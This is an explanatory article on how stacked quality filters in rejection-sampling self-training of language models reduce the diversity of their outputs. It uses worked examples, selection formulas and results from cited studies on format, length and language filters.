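# How stacked quality filters reduce diversity when language models train on their own output

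## How a model is trained on its own filtered output

Self-training means fine-tuning a language model on text that it, or an earlier version of it, generated. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, which makes similar text more probable. A language model draws each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, so one prompt can yield many different responses. In a widely used form of self-training, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a developer samples several responses to each prompt, keeps those that pass a set of checks, and fine-tunes the model on them. Each cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning is called a round, and developers often run several in a row.

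The method can make a model more accurate without new human-written answers, but it can also make the model's responses more alike. A check, or filter, discards some responses that are acceptable but unusual, and stacked filters keep only the responses that pass every filter. The model then learns from the remaining responses and generates the next round.

### One prompt through one round

In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on training models with human feedback, Lambert divides the process into four stages: choosing prompts, generating several responses to each, ranking the responses with a reward model, and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring ones. A reward model is trained to give a response a score that predicts human preference. Lambert notes that the practical details are poorly documented in the literature, so the example that follows, including its numbers, is invented.

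In one prompt, a theatre charges £12 for an adult and £7 for a child, and nine people pay £83 in total. The task is to find how many of them are children, and the correct answer is five. The developer samples sixteen responses from the model. Eight set up two equations and solve them. Four start from the £108 that nine adults would pay and divide the £25 excess by the £5 difference in price. The remaining four try one split of adults and children after another until the total comes to £83.

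A script checks that each response ends with a line consisting of "Answer:" and a number, because another program has to read the result. It discards an equation solution that broke off mid-line when the model hit its output limit. It also discards an all-adults solution that reaches the correct answer but ends with "so five of them are children". A 200-word limit then removes an equation solution that starts over twice and contradicts itself, along with a trial solution that tests all ten possible splits. The repetition check rejects any response in which the same four-word sequence occurs more than three times. This removes a trial solution stuck in a loop, but also a sound one that words each attempt the same way.

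Ten responses reach the judge, a language model prompted to grade each from 1 to 10, and the developer keeps those graded 8 or higher. The judge gives low grades to an equation solution with the wrong result, a two-line all-adults solution that explains little, and the last remaining trial solution, which it marks down as guesswork. Seven responses survive: five with equations, two with the all-adults method and none by trial. Of the nine responses removed in total, four were defective and five reached the right answer by sound reasoning.

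The developer fine-tunes the model on these seven responses together with the survivors from thousands of other prompts. Training raises the probability of each word in the kept responses, given the words before it. The trial method becomes less likely only indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and other responses gain. For the next round, the developer draws sixteen new responses from the updated model. If the model copied the kept mix exactly, about eleven would use equations, about five would use the all-adults method, and none would use trial. A real model usually moves only part of the way towards that mix, and trial solutions that survived on other prompts help preserve the method. But the same four checks now filter a pool that already contains more of the kinds of response they pass.

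In symbols, let M₍ₜ₋₁₎ be the model at the start of round t, x a prompt, y a response, and f₁ to f₄ the filters, each equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training set is

Dₜ = {(x, y) : y sampled from M₍ₜ₋₁₎ given x, and f₁(x,y) · f₂(x,y) · f₃(x,y) · f₄(x,y) = 1},

and fine-tuning M₍ₜ₋₁₎ on Dₜ gives Mₜ. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, ran this loop with a single filter, the correctness of the final answer, and sampled 50 responses per problem in every round. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes a version in which the model scores its own responses and the developer keeps those above a threshold. Stacks occur in practice too. *EvolveSearch* (2025), on a system that answers questions by searching, applies three selection rules in sequence before fine-tuning, beginning with a minimum reward.

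### Why developers filter

A model's raw samples are often bad. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program passed the tests for 70.2% of them. Most of the gap comes from problems for which the model could write a working program but usually did not. Fine-tuning the model only on programs that pass gives it better examples than its average output, whereas fine-tuning on every sample would also teach it the failures.

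Besides errors, a model's output can contain truncated responses and loops. A response that reaches the output limit stops mid-sentence, and a model trained on many such fragments may learn to do the same. Loops arise when repeating a phrase makes the model more likely to repeat it again. Rules for format, length and repetition catch much of this with almost no compute, which is a reason to run them before a judge that needs a model call for every response.

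These rules test proxies for quality. The theatre script checks whether a program can find the number, which has little to do with whether the reasoning is sound. A developer may reasonably accept that the rules reject some good responses, since generating another sample takes little compute and a bad training example does lasting harm. But this assumes that all good responses are interchangeable, which is true only if the rejected ones resemble the kept ones.

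### Style, strategy and where variety sits

Style is how a response is worded and laid out, including its tone, length, structure and language. Strategy is the method used to reach the answer. The two-line all-adults solution and a chatty, page-long version of it use the same strategy in different styles. A filter aimed at style can still remove a strategy when the two are correlated. For example, trying out splits takes more words than solving equations and is inherently repetitive, so a filter against long or repetitive responses can remove it.

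Selection rules can affect variety within one prompt differently from variety across prompts. A model might offer sixteen distinct plots for every story request and yet open every story with a character waking up. One rule in *EvolveSearch* keeps only the attempt with the most tool use for each query, to make the training data more diverse. This stops a few queries from crowding out the rest, but it also discards the other ways of handling each query. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four scored responses each, selecting the best response to each prompt represents all five prompts, while selecting the five best responses overall takes two from one prompt and none from the prompt whose best response scored only 0.6. Hard prompts may therefore drop out of training altogether.

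### Measures of diversity

Lexical diversity is the variety of words and short phrases across a set of responses. The simplest measure, distinct n-grams, divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) by the total number, and is often averaged over n from 1 to 5. Longer texts tend to score lower because they reuse common words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) computed a related score, the sum of these ratios for n from 1 to 4, on human-written news articles. The full articles, averaging about 452 words, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences alone scored 3.04. A filter that removes long responses could therefore raise the score without adding variety.

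One correction divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws. With U different n-grams out of T total and a vocabulary of size V, this expectation-adjusted score is U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ)).

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a machine translation score for the overlap between a translation and a reference text. It scores each response against the others and averages the results, so a high value means low diversity. In the news data, it depended much less on length than the n-gram ratios did. Like those ratios, it measures only shared wording, so a set of close paraphrases can score as diverse.

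Semantic diversity is variety of meaning. Researchers usually measure it with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses, so it is 0 when all the vectors point in the same direction.

Lexical and semantic diversity can move in opposite directions. Suppose someone asks whether the ice on a pond is safe and gets four answers: "Yes, the ice is safe today"; "No, the ice is unsafe today"; "Go ahead, it will hold you"; "Stay off, someone might fall through". Of their 24 words, 20 are different, which gives a single-word distinct score of 0.83. If a filter drops both warnings, the two remaining answers share no words, so the score rises to 1.0 even though only the opinion that the ice is safe remains.

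The same thing happens in real models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 before and after it was trained as an assistant. On story writing, the reasoning version's expectation-adjusted lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had crowdworkers write sets of responses with either high or low variety of content, and encouraged varied wording in both. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, report that for completions of short prompts in one subset of this data, a single cut-off on distinct n-grams separated the two kinds of set no better than chance (51%), while one on sentence embeddings reached 85%. On the full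 data the figures were 75% and 90%, so wording carries some information about meaning.

Embedding distance also has faults. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items. They changed one property at a time: how many categories a set contains (variety), how evenly the items are spread over them (balance), and how far apart the categories are (disparity). Average pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives on all three properties, and its results changed with the embedding model. An embedding model trained to recognise style could not detect differences in meaning. An ordinary embedding model may also place "the ice is safe" close to "the ice is unsafe" because they share a topic. For such cases, Karouzos and colleagues add a classifier that estimates whether one response implies or contradicts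 another.

The Vendi score expresses diversity as an effective number of different responses. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines it from a table K of similarities between all n responses, in which each response has similarity 1 to itself. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ). It equals 1 when all responses are identical and n when they have nothing in common. For a given number of distinct groups, the score is lower when their sizes are uneven. If two responses to the theatre problem have similarity 1 when they use the same strategy and 0 otherwise, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of responses using each strategy. The original pool, with eight, four and four responses per strategy, has a Vendi score of 2.83, and the surviving pool, with five and two, has a score of 1.82. The score depends on how similarity is measured. Researchers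 commonly compute similarity from sentence embeddings, which may not reflect a change of strategy.

For mathematics, Wu and colleagues extract every equation from the responses and compute the share that are unique. This measure, called distinct equations, reflects differences in strategy better than measures of wording do, but two solutions that differ only in variable names may count as different, and solutions written without equations are not counted.

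Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n samples, with n at least k, and counting the c correct ones. The estimate for one problem is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct responses in ten, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Varied sampling helps when k is large. For one of their models, the best sampling temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where a higher temperature makes unlikely words more frequent. Pass@k measures diversity only indirectly, because it also rises with accuracy, and a model that repeats one correct solution word for word scores 1.

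Every measure except pass@k also ignores quality. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that randomly chosen sentences can look diverse in both wording and meaning. A diversity score may therefore fall simply because a filter has removed nonsense.

### What is at stake

Lower diversity doesn't hurt a user who asks a question with one right answer and takes the first reply, but it can reduce the benefit of repeated sampling. In majority voting, a system samples many responses and returns the most frequent answer, which helps only if the errors differ from one another. Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo 3 models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting over 16 samples added 15 percentage points for the model with twice the diversity among its correct responses and 7 points for the other model.

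Later training also depends on variety, because a model can learn only from solutions it sometimes produces. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined reinforcement learning, in which a model's own attempts earn rewards, and counted the different answers models gave. On questions the model had not yet answered correctly, it gave fewer different answers than it had before training. The loss of variety on solved problems had apparently spread to unsolved ones.

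In creative work, variety is part of what people want. A judge preferred stories from the fully trained Olmo 3 models to the original's in more than 97% of comparisons, yet the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A reader who sees only one story is better off, but a writer looking for ideas may not be. The loss is harder to assess on contested topics. Embedding distance on those prompts fell by 78% in the reasoning version of the model, but Karouzos and colleagues caution that people cannot tell from such a figure which points of view have been lost.

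## How several filters together change the mix of responses

In the theatre example, four checks removed all the trial solutions to one problem. Whether a model loses a method altogether depends on how often solutions that use it pass, compared with other solutions, over thousands of prompts and several rounds. A short formula covers any number of filters.

### The share of a style among the survivors

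Let p(s) be the share of responses in style s before filtering, and a(s) the style's pass rate, meaning the fraction of its responses that get through the whole stack. The fraction of all responses that are in style s and survive is p(s)·a(s). Dividing it by the fraction that survives from all styles together gives the style's share among the survivors:

p′(s) = p(s)·a(s) / ā, where ā = Σ p(s)·a(s).

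The denominator ā is the average pass rate. A style gains share if it passes more often than average and loses share if it passes less often. The same formula works for strategies. In a comparison of two styles, ā cancels out, so the change in their relative shares depends only on the ratio of their pass rates. A stack that keeps 8% of one style and 4% of another halves the second relative to the first, as does a stack that keeps 80% and 40%.

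Biologists use this equation to describe natural selection. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes a type's new frequency as its old frequency times its fitness, divided by average fitness. The pass rate corresponds to fitness here.

If the filters' errors are independent within a style, meaning that failing one check doesn't change a response's chance of failing another, then a(s) is the product of the separate pass rates for that style. Suppose 80% of a model's responses are numbered steps, 20% are continuous prose, and all of them are acceptable. The following pass rates are invented.

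| Filter | Numbered steps | Continuous prose | Prose rate divided by steps rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Length | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Repetition | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Judge | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| All four | 0.686 | 0.413 | 0.60 |

Of 1,000 responses, 200 are prose. The format filter leaves 760 responses in steps and 180 in prose, so 19.1% are prose. That share falls to 17.5% after the length filter, 16.7% after the repetition filter, and 13.1% after the judge, which leaves 549 responses in steps and 83 in prose.

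This example assumes exact refitting, which means that the fine-tuned model produces the two styles in the same proportions as the responses that passed the filters, and that each style keeps its pass rate in the next round. Every round then multiplies the ratio of prose to steps by 0.60. Over five rounds, the share of prose falls from 20% to 13.1%, 8.3%, 5.2%, 3.2% and 1.9%.

The format filter alone would have left prose at 16.0% after five rounds, a change that a developer might well overlook. The three rules without the judge would have left it at 7.7%, and the judge alone at 5.6%. Because the ratios multiply, adding a mildly biased filter has the same effect as running the existing stack for an extra fraction of a round.

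Real filters can be much more unequal than these. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes training a model on software projects it wrote itself, filtered by a series of increasingly demanding checks. Of 888 candidate projects, 887 passed a check that the project builds, and only 73 of those also passed a strict launch check. Rejecting one candidate in 888 can hardly alter the mix, so in such a stack nearly all the selection happens at the launch check.

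### Independent and overlapping rejections

Multiplying the pass rates is correct only if the rejections are independent. At one extreme, the judge rejects every response that the three rules reject, and some others. The stack's pass rates are then the same as the judge's, 0.80 for steps and 0.60 for prose. At the other extreme, no response fails more than one filter, so the rejection rates add up and the pass rates are 0.65 for steps and 0.25 for prose.

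| Share of prose after round | Judge's rejections contain all others | Independent rejections | No response fails twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 13.1% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 8.3% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The overlap may also differ between styles. If the filters' rejections overlapped completely for prose and not at all for steps, the combined pass rates would be 0.60 for prose and 0.65 for steps, and prose would still have a 14.4% share after five rounds. A developer therefore can't work out the effect of a stack from the separate pass rates alone, but can measure it by counting the responses in each style that pass every filter.

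The realistic case seems to depend on the kind of filter. Rules that target different faults tend to reject different texts. *Dolma* (2024), which documents a large open collection of text for training language models, compares the web documents that its filters flagged for removal and finds generally low correlations between the filters. One set of quality rules correlated negatively with the removal of duplicates, which is closer to the case in the last column of the table. These results are for web pages, though, and model responses may have more uniform faults.

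Judges overlap much more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the effective number of independent judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ), gives 2.18 for k = 9 judges. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds an effective number of 3.51 for ten open-weight judges, with shared errors that persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

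A second or third judge in a stack will therefore often reject the same responses as the first, which limits how much each added judge narrows the mix and how much it protects against bad responses. However, both studies measured errors against human labels or preferences, and two judges could make the same mistakes about correctness without both penalizing continuous prose.

Two filters can also put the same style at a disadvantage even when their rejections are almost uncorrelated. In the worked example, the rejections of the length filter and the judge have a correlation of only 0.03 over the whole pool, yet both filters pass prose less often than steps. Correlation measures whether the filters reject the same responses, but the mix of styles depends on whether they both reject the same style more often.

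### What a rising pass rate can mean

Developers can easily monitor the average pass rate, and a rise looks like progress, since more of the model's output now meets the standard. But the average also rises when the styles that pass most often crowd out the others. If each style's pass rate stays fixed, the average in the next round is

Σ p′(s)·a(s) = Σ p(s)·a(s)² / ā.

Subtracting ā gives the increase:

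(Σ p(s)·a(s)² − ā²) / ā = Var(a) / ā.

Here Var(a) is the variance of the pass rates, with each style weighted by its share. In the worked example, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.686 − 0.413)², or 0.0119, and the average pass rate is 0.631. The formula gives an increase of 0.019, which matches the rise in the pass rate from 63.1% to 65.0%. The pass rate reaches 67.7% in the fifth round, although neither style has improved.

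The increase is large when styles pass at very different rates, and it shrinks as one style takes over. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a related result. When a model trains repeatedly on selected samples, its expected reward grows with the variance of the reward until that variance vanishes.

In practice the pass rates of the styles change too. Frank's full equation has a second term for this, and applied to filtering it reads

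change in ā = Var(a) / ā + Σ p′(s)·Δa(s),

where Δa(s) is the change in the pass rate of style s. The first term is the effect of the changing mix. The second is positive if the model makes fewer mistakes within a style, but also if a judge becomes more lenient. In biology, Lively and Wade (2022), in *Host–parasite coevolution*, use the same split to separate natural selection on a parasite from changes in its hosts. In their simulations, the changes in the hosts at times outweighed the effect of selection, so that the parasite's average fitness fell even while selection was raising it. A pass rate could likewise stay flat or fall while the mix narrows, for instance if a developer replaces the judge with a stricter one between rounds.

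*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a case in which the second term was probably large. A language agent often spoke its private reasoning aloud. After fine-tuning on filtered samples, the share of its outputs with this fault fell from 61% to 26%, and its correctness on the training scenarios rose from 64% to 74%. A higher pass rate after such a change reflects better responses.

A developer can tell the two terms apart by recording the pass rate of each style separately. A change of mix cannot raise the average pass rate above that of the highest-passing style, so in the worked example an average above 68.6% would have to come from better responses or a more lenient filter.

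For some filters, the average pass rate is uninformative from the start. One filter in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) keeps the quarter of samples that the model itself finds most predictable, so its pass rate is 25% in every round, however the mix of responses changes. The paper also proves that once a model accepts everything it generates, and the pass rate is therefore 100%, fine-tuning on the accepted samples is identical to fine-tuning without a filter.

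### Filters that pass all acceptable responses equally

If every acceptable style has the same pass rate, the formula multiplies all their shares by the same number, so their relative proportions don't change, however strict the filter is. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a checker that rejects only wrong answers. The correct responses keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model. By a standard measure, the resulting distribution is the closest to the original of all those that contain only correct responses, and the paper uses it as the target for a training method.

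A style can lose share under a quality filter because its responses have a higher error rate. Suppose 80 of 100 responses solve a problem with equations, 72 of them correctly, and 20 solve it by trial, 9 of them correctly. A perfect checker keeps 81 responses and lowers the share of the trial method from 20% to 11%. Among the correct responses, though, the ratio of equations to trial is 72 to 9 both before and after filtering. To find out whether a filter is biased against a style, a developer has to compare pass rates among acceptable responses only, and has to identify those responses independently of the filter.

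### Losing a style by chance

Even a filter that favors no style can eliminate a rare one if few responses survive. If a style has a share p among the responses that pass and the developer keeps M of them, the chance that none of the M is in that style is (1 − p)ᴹ. For a style with a 5% share and four responses kept, this is 0.95⁴, or 81%. With 73 kept, as in the software example, a 5% style would be missing only 2% of the time, but a 1% style would be missing 48% of the time.

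*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) derives the same expression for words in a body of text that models repeatedly regenerate, and distinguishes this process, drift, from selection. Drift does not change a style's expected share. The 5% style appears among four survivors in only 19% of cases, but it then makes up at least a quarter of them, so its expected share is still 5%. However, random changes accumulate over the rounds, and in Riis's model a word that disappears can never return if new text replaces all the old text. In genetics, the same process causes the random loss of rare gene variants from small populations.

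Riis's simple models give zero probability to anything absent from their training text, but a fine-tuned language model can usually still write continuous prose after a training round that included none. Responses that pass the filters for other prompts also help preserve a general style. The features most at risk of being lost by chance are therefore those specific to one prompt, such as an unusual proof of a particular theorem.

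Selection and chance reinforce each other, because the rarer the filters make a type of response, the more likely it is to be missing from the survivors by chance. At its initial share of 20%, continuous prose would be missing from four survivors 41% of the time. This rises to 57% after one round of the biased stack and to 92% after five rounds, when its share is 1.9%. However, chance alone often doesn't explain a disappearance. In the theatre example, choosing seven of the sixteen responses at random would have missed all four trial solutions only 7% of the time.

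### How closely a model follows its survivors

Exact refitting makes two assumptions that have opposing effects. The first is that the model perfectly reproduces the mix of styles in the surviving responses. If it moved only halfway towards that mix each round, prose would be at 7.4% after five rounds instead of 1.9%.

The second assumption is that each style keeps its pass rate, which implies that the model learns the mix of styles from the responses that passed but nothing about why they passed. If the model instead copied those responses in every respect, the rules stayed fixed, and the judge always gave the same response the same grade, the second round would reject nothing and prose would stay at 13.1%. Real models probably learn to avoid some faults and keep producing others. The later figures in the five-round sequence are therefore much less certain than the first.

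Training can also narrow the mix more than the filters do. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) models several training methods as continuous flows of probability between solutions. In its equations for STaR, an early method that trains a model on its own correct solutions, the advantage of one correct solution over another is proportional to the difference between their probabilities. A solution that starts out slightly more probable therefore gains faster and eventually takes over, even though the filter accepts both equally. In the same analysis, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores attempts against others at the same prompt, keeps the ratio between correct solutions constant on average, but random variation between training batches gradually lets a few of them dominate.

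This only seems to conflict with the result for an even-handed filter. Kruszewski and colleagues describe the distribution that filtering produces, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe how a training process might move towards it or past it. Which description fits better depends on details like the number of training steps between fresh samples. The procedure reported in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, for example, differs from both. In each round, the developers add the new survivors to 111 original projects and retrain from the base model, so the original examples keep influencing the mix.

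### Why stacking can still be worthwhile

Pass rates multiply across filters, which shrinks the share of an unusual style but also removes bad responses. Suppose half the pool is defective, and each of three independent filters passes 90% of the good responses and 30% of the defective ones. One filter raises the share of good responses among those that pass from 50% to 75%. All three raise it to 96%, but they also discard 27% of the good responses.

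*Mind the Gap* tests this on 1,320 grade-school maths problems. For each problem, a model wrote 128 solutions and then checked each one in three ways. The first verifier ranked each problem's solutions by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" and kept the top fifth. The second had the model write a brief justification and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The third had it write a justification and a score from 1 to 10, and kept solutions that scored at least 8. The stack kept only solutions that passed all three. The table shows the results for the open Qwen-2 models, with gains in percentage points over the accuracy of the unfiltered solutions.

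| Model size (parameters) | Unfiltered accuracy | Gain, probability of "Correct" | Gain, verdict | Gain, score | Gain, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 3.39 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 3.11 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 5.27 | 1.26 | 2.78 | 7.61 |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 4.66 | 2.36 | 1.97 | 5.46 |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.38 | 2.51 | 2.08 | 3.65 |

For the three larger models, all three verifiers together selected more accurate solutions than any single verifier. The verifiers' outputs correlated only weakly, which helps explain why combining them worked. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, however, using only the first and third verifiers gained 7.68 points, slightly more than using all three.

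The smallest model is an exception, since its stack did slightly worse than the first verifier alone. Its other two verifiers could barely recognise correct solutions, so they had little to add. However, a longer table in the same work lists a gain of 3.01 for the first verifier on this model, which would put the stack slightly ahead.

Across all 21 models in that longer table, the three-way stack beat the best single verifier in 16 cases. The failures include some larger models. For Qwen-1.5 with 14 billion parameters, the first verifier alone lowered accuracy by 6.09 points and the full stack lowered it by 5.60, while the other two verifiers together raised it by 2.45. Because a response must pass every filter, good filters cannot restore what a bad one rejects. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) likewise finds that simply pooling weak verifiers is not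 enough for reliable selection, partly because their accuracy varies widely.

The experiment measured the accuracy of the kept solutions, but accuracy could rise while uncommon methods disappeared. Keeping the top fifth leaves about 26 of the 128 solutions before the other verifiers reject any. A correct method used in 5% of the solutions would be missing from those 26 about a quarter of the time by chance alone, and more often if the verifiers were biased against it.

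Whether another filter is worth adding also depends on the kind of mistake existing filters make. *Veritas* (2026) compares automatically generated checkers with official ones on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents. The official checkers more often accepted wrong solutions, and another filter can catch some of those. The generated checkers mainly rejected correct solutions. Stacking makes that problem worse, because a solution that one checker wrongly rejects stays out of the training set even if the others accept it.

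## What format, length and repetition filters remove

Rules for format, length and repetition use only surface features of a response, so they are prone to rejecting acceptable responses, a problem that stacking makes worse. How many they reject, and of which kinds, depends on the exact rule and its threshold. Few researchers have measured this in self-training. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning or from distillation, in which a model learns from the responses of another, usually stronger model.

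### Format

Most format rules require the final answer in a fixed place, where a program can find it and compare it with a reference answer. *ReThinker* (2026) describes a scientific reasoning system that must put its result inside a pair of answer tags. Developers of mathematics models commonly ask for the answer in a box, which the model produces with a typesetting command. Such a rule has no threshold to relax, so it rejects any correct answer given in an ordinary closing sentence, as in the theatre example.

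A response can also follow the layout and still fail because the program marks its correct answer wrong. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 responses to maths problems, all with boxed answers that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models re-examined the answers, and both judged 38.5% of them correct. The most common cause of the checker's errors was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting differences, such as a missing space, and differences in notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

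That figure is a share of the rejected responses, so it doesn't show how many correct ones the checker rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such programs, reports that their average recall, the share of correct answers they accept, is 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics but only 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. The checkers do worst on answers that are lists or phrases. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of a sample of 50,000 answers that the model Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The checker could reject even a multiple-choice answer if the response described the option instead of giving its letter.

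Average recall also doesn't show which correct answers the checker rejects. The causes that Xu and colleagues list suggest it rejects some notations much more often than others.

The losses also cluster by prompt. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between checking failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. In one comparison early in Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the checker rejected every response to 50% of the prompts, while the language models rejected every response to only 35%. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the 15% of prompts that make up the difference would drop out of the training set even though the model had solved them.

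Models learn a required format quickly. In one experiment in *Mind the Gap*, Qwen-1.5 models judged their own solutions to grade-school maths problems and then trained on the ones they judged correct. After one round, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were more accurate than the solutions they had trained on, because they had learned the answer format. Before training, the models scored higher when a correct answer counted anywhere in the response than when it counted only in the required format. This difference disappeared after the first round, so part of the measured gain came from using the required format.

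If other models learn as fast, a format filter rejects little after the first round, so its bias acts mostly in that round. In the worked example with numbered steps and continuous prose, the bias applied in every round. The filter removes a way of ending a response, which matters little to a user unless some strategy tends to come with that ending.

Layout and language rules can also filter the reasoning itself. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers sampled several solutions per prompt from an intermediate version of the model and kept only correct ones. They also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because the output was sometimes chaotic and hard to read. They collected about 600,000 reasoning samples this way. In describing this step, they don't give thresholds or say how many correct solutions the readability rules removed.

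All three rules can discard sound work. The limit on paragraph length removes a proof written as one continuous argument. The ban on code blocks removes a solution that uses a short program to list every case in a counting problem, and the language rule removes Chinese reasoning that borrows the English word "undefined". The developers chose these rules for the sake of readers. They acknowledge that the unpolished reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning alone, may have potential that human habits of thought do not capture.

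Language mixing is the best measured of these features. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave models 500 competition maths problems in both Chinese and English. QwQ-32B-Preview switched language at least once in 77.4% of its responses to the Chinese versions and 0.6% of its responses to the English ones. A filter that rejected every response with a switch would therefore keep less than a quarter of the model's responses to the Chinese versions and nearly all of its responses to the English ones.

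Responses that mix languages aren't necessarily worse. When Li and colleagues made the model answer the Chinese prompts only in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. They applied the restriction while the model was writing, so these experiments don't show how training on filtered responses affects a model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an experiment slightly closer to that case, in which rewarding a smaller model for staying in one language during reinforcement learning left its maths performance about the same and slightly lowered its coding performance.

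*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that models mix languages more on harder tasks. A strict language filter may therefore remove more solutions to hard problems than to easy ones, even if the developer only wants readable text. Allowing some mixing would reduce this loss. In QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to Chinese prompts, only about 4% of the text was in another language, so a filter that allowed 10%, for example, would probably keep most of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) take this approach with distilled legal reasoning in *LegalOne*, discarding only responses that mix Chinese and English beyond a preset limit.

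### Length

A length filter sets a maximum, a minimum or both. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) describes a filter that keeps answers of 200 to 8,000 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. This filter would remove the two-line solution to the theatre problem because it is too short. Manual checks showed that the longest responses often contained errors in logic or calculation. Some also relied on substituting specific values, which the developers considered a shortcut that fails in general. The maximum was therefore partly a way to remove this strategy, even though it is sound for some problems, including the theatre problem.

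Other developers derive the cutoff from the responses themselves. *SEER* (2025), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, first discards invalid outputs. It then discards every response longer than the median length plus the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. This rule removes about a quarter of the valid responses if their lengths are symmetric around the median, and usually more if a few are very long.

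Recomputing such a cutoff in every round would make it fall. Suppose lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 8,000 tokens. The median is 4,000, the median absolute deviation is 2,000, and the cutoff is 6,000. If the model exactly reproduced the surviving lengths each time, the cutoff would be 4,500 in the second round and 3,375 in the third. A fixed cutoff of 6,000 would reject nothing after the first round.

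A single length cutoff for all prompts removes good solutions to the hardest ones along with weak attempts. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that harder questions need longer reasoning, but that among several attempts at the same question, the shorter ones are preferable. A cutoff set separately for each prompt would therefore remove mainly weak attempts.

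*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) tested single length cutoffs on finished reasoning for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A limit of 12,000 words worked better than no limit for both years of the competition, but much lower limits quickly became harmful. The tests covered only the selection of finished responses, with no training afterwards.

Most experiments that train on the selected responses use distilled reasoning. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), models trained with a higher length limit performed better, but they also had more examples to train on. *Select2Reason* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing equal-sized subsets of the longest, middle and shortest responses. Training on the shortest could lower a model's overall performance. The longest contained more reflection, planning and backtracking (returning to an earlier step after a failed attempt).

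More exploration isn't always better, though. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) argues that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning too often branches into new ideas without following them through. Models trained on this reasoning do the same, so the paper proposes removing the responses that branch most. A maximum length might remove some of these responses, but it can't distinguish them from long solutions in which exploration helps.

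Researchers have studied minimum lengths less. In reinforcement learning experiments, *LSPO* (2025) found that excluding the shortest responses slightly lowered performance in training and testing. Short responses were more often correct, so a minimum length may remove some of a model's best responses.

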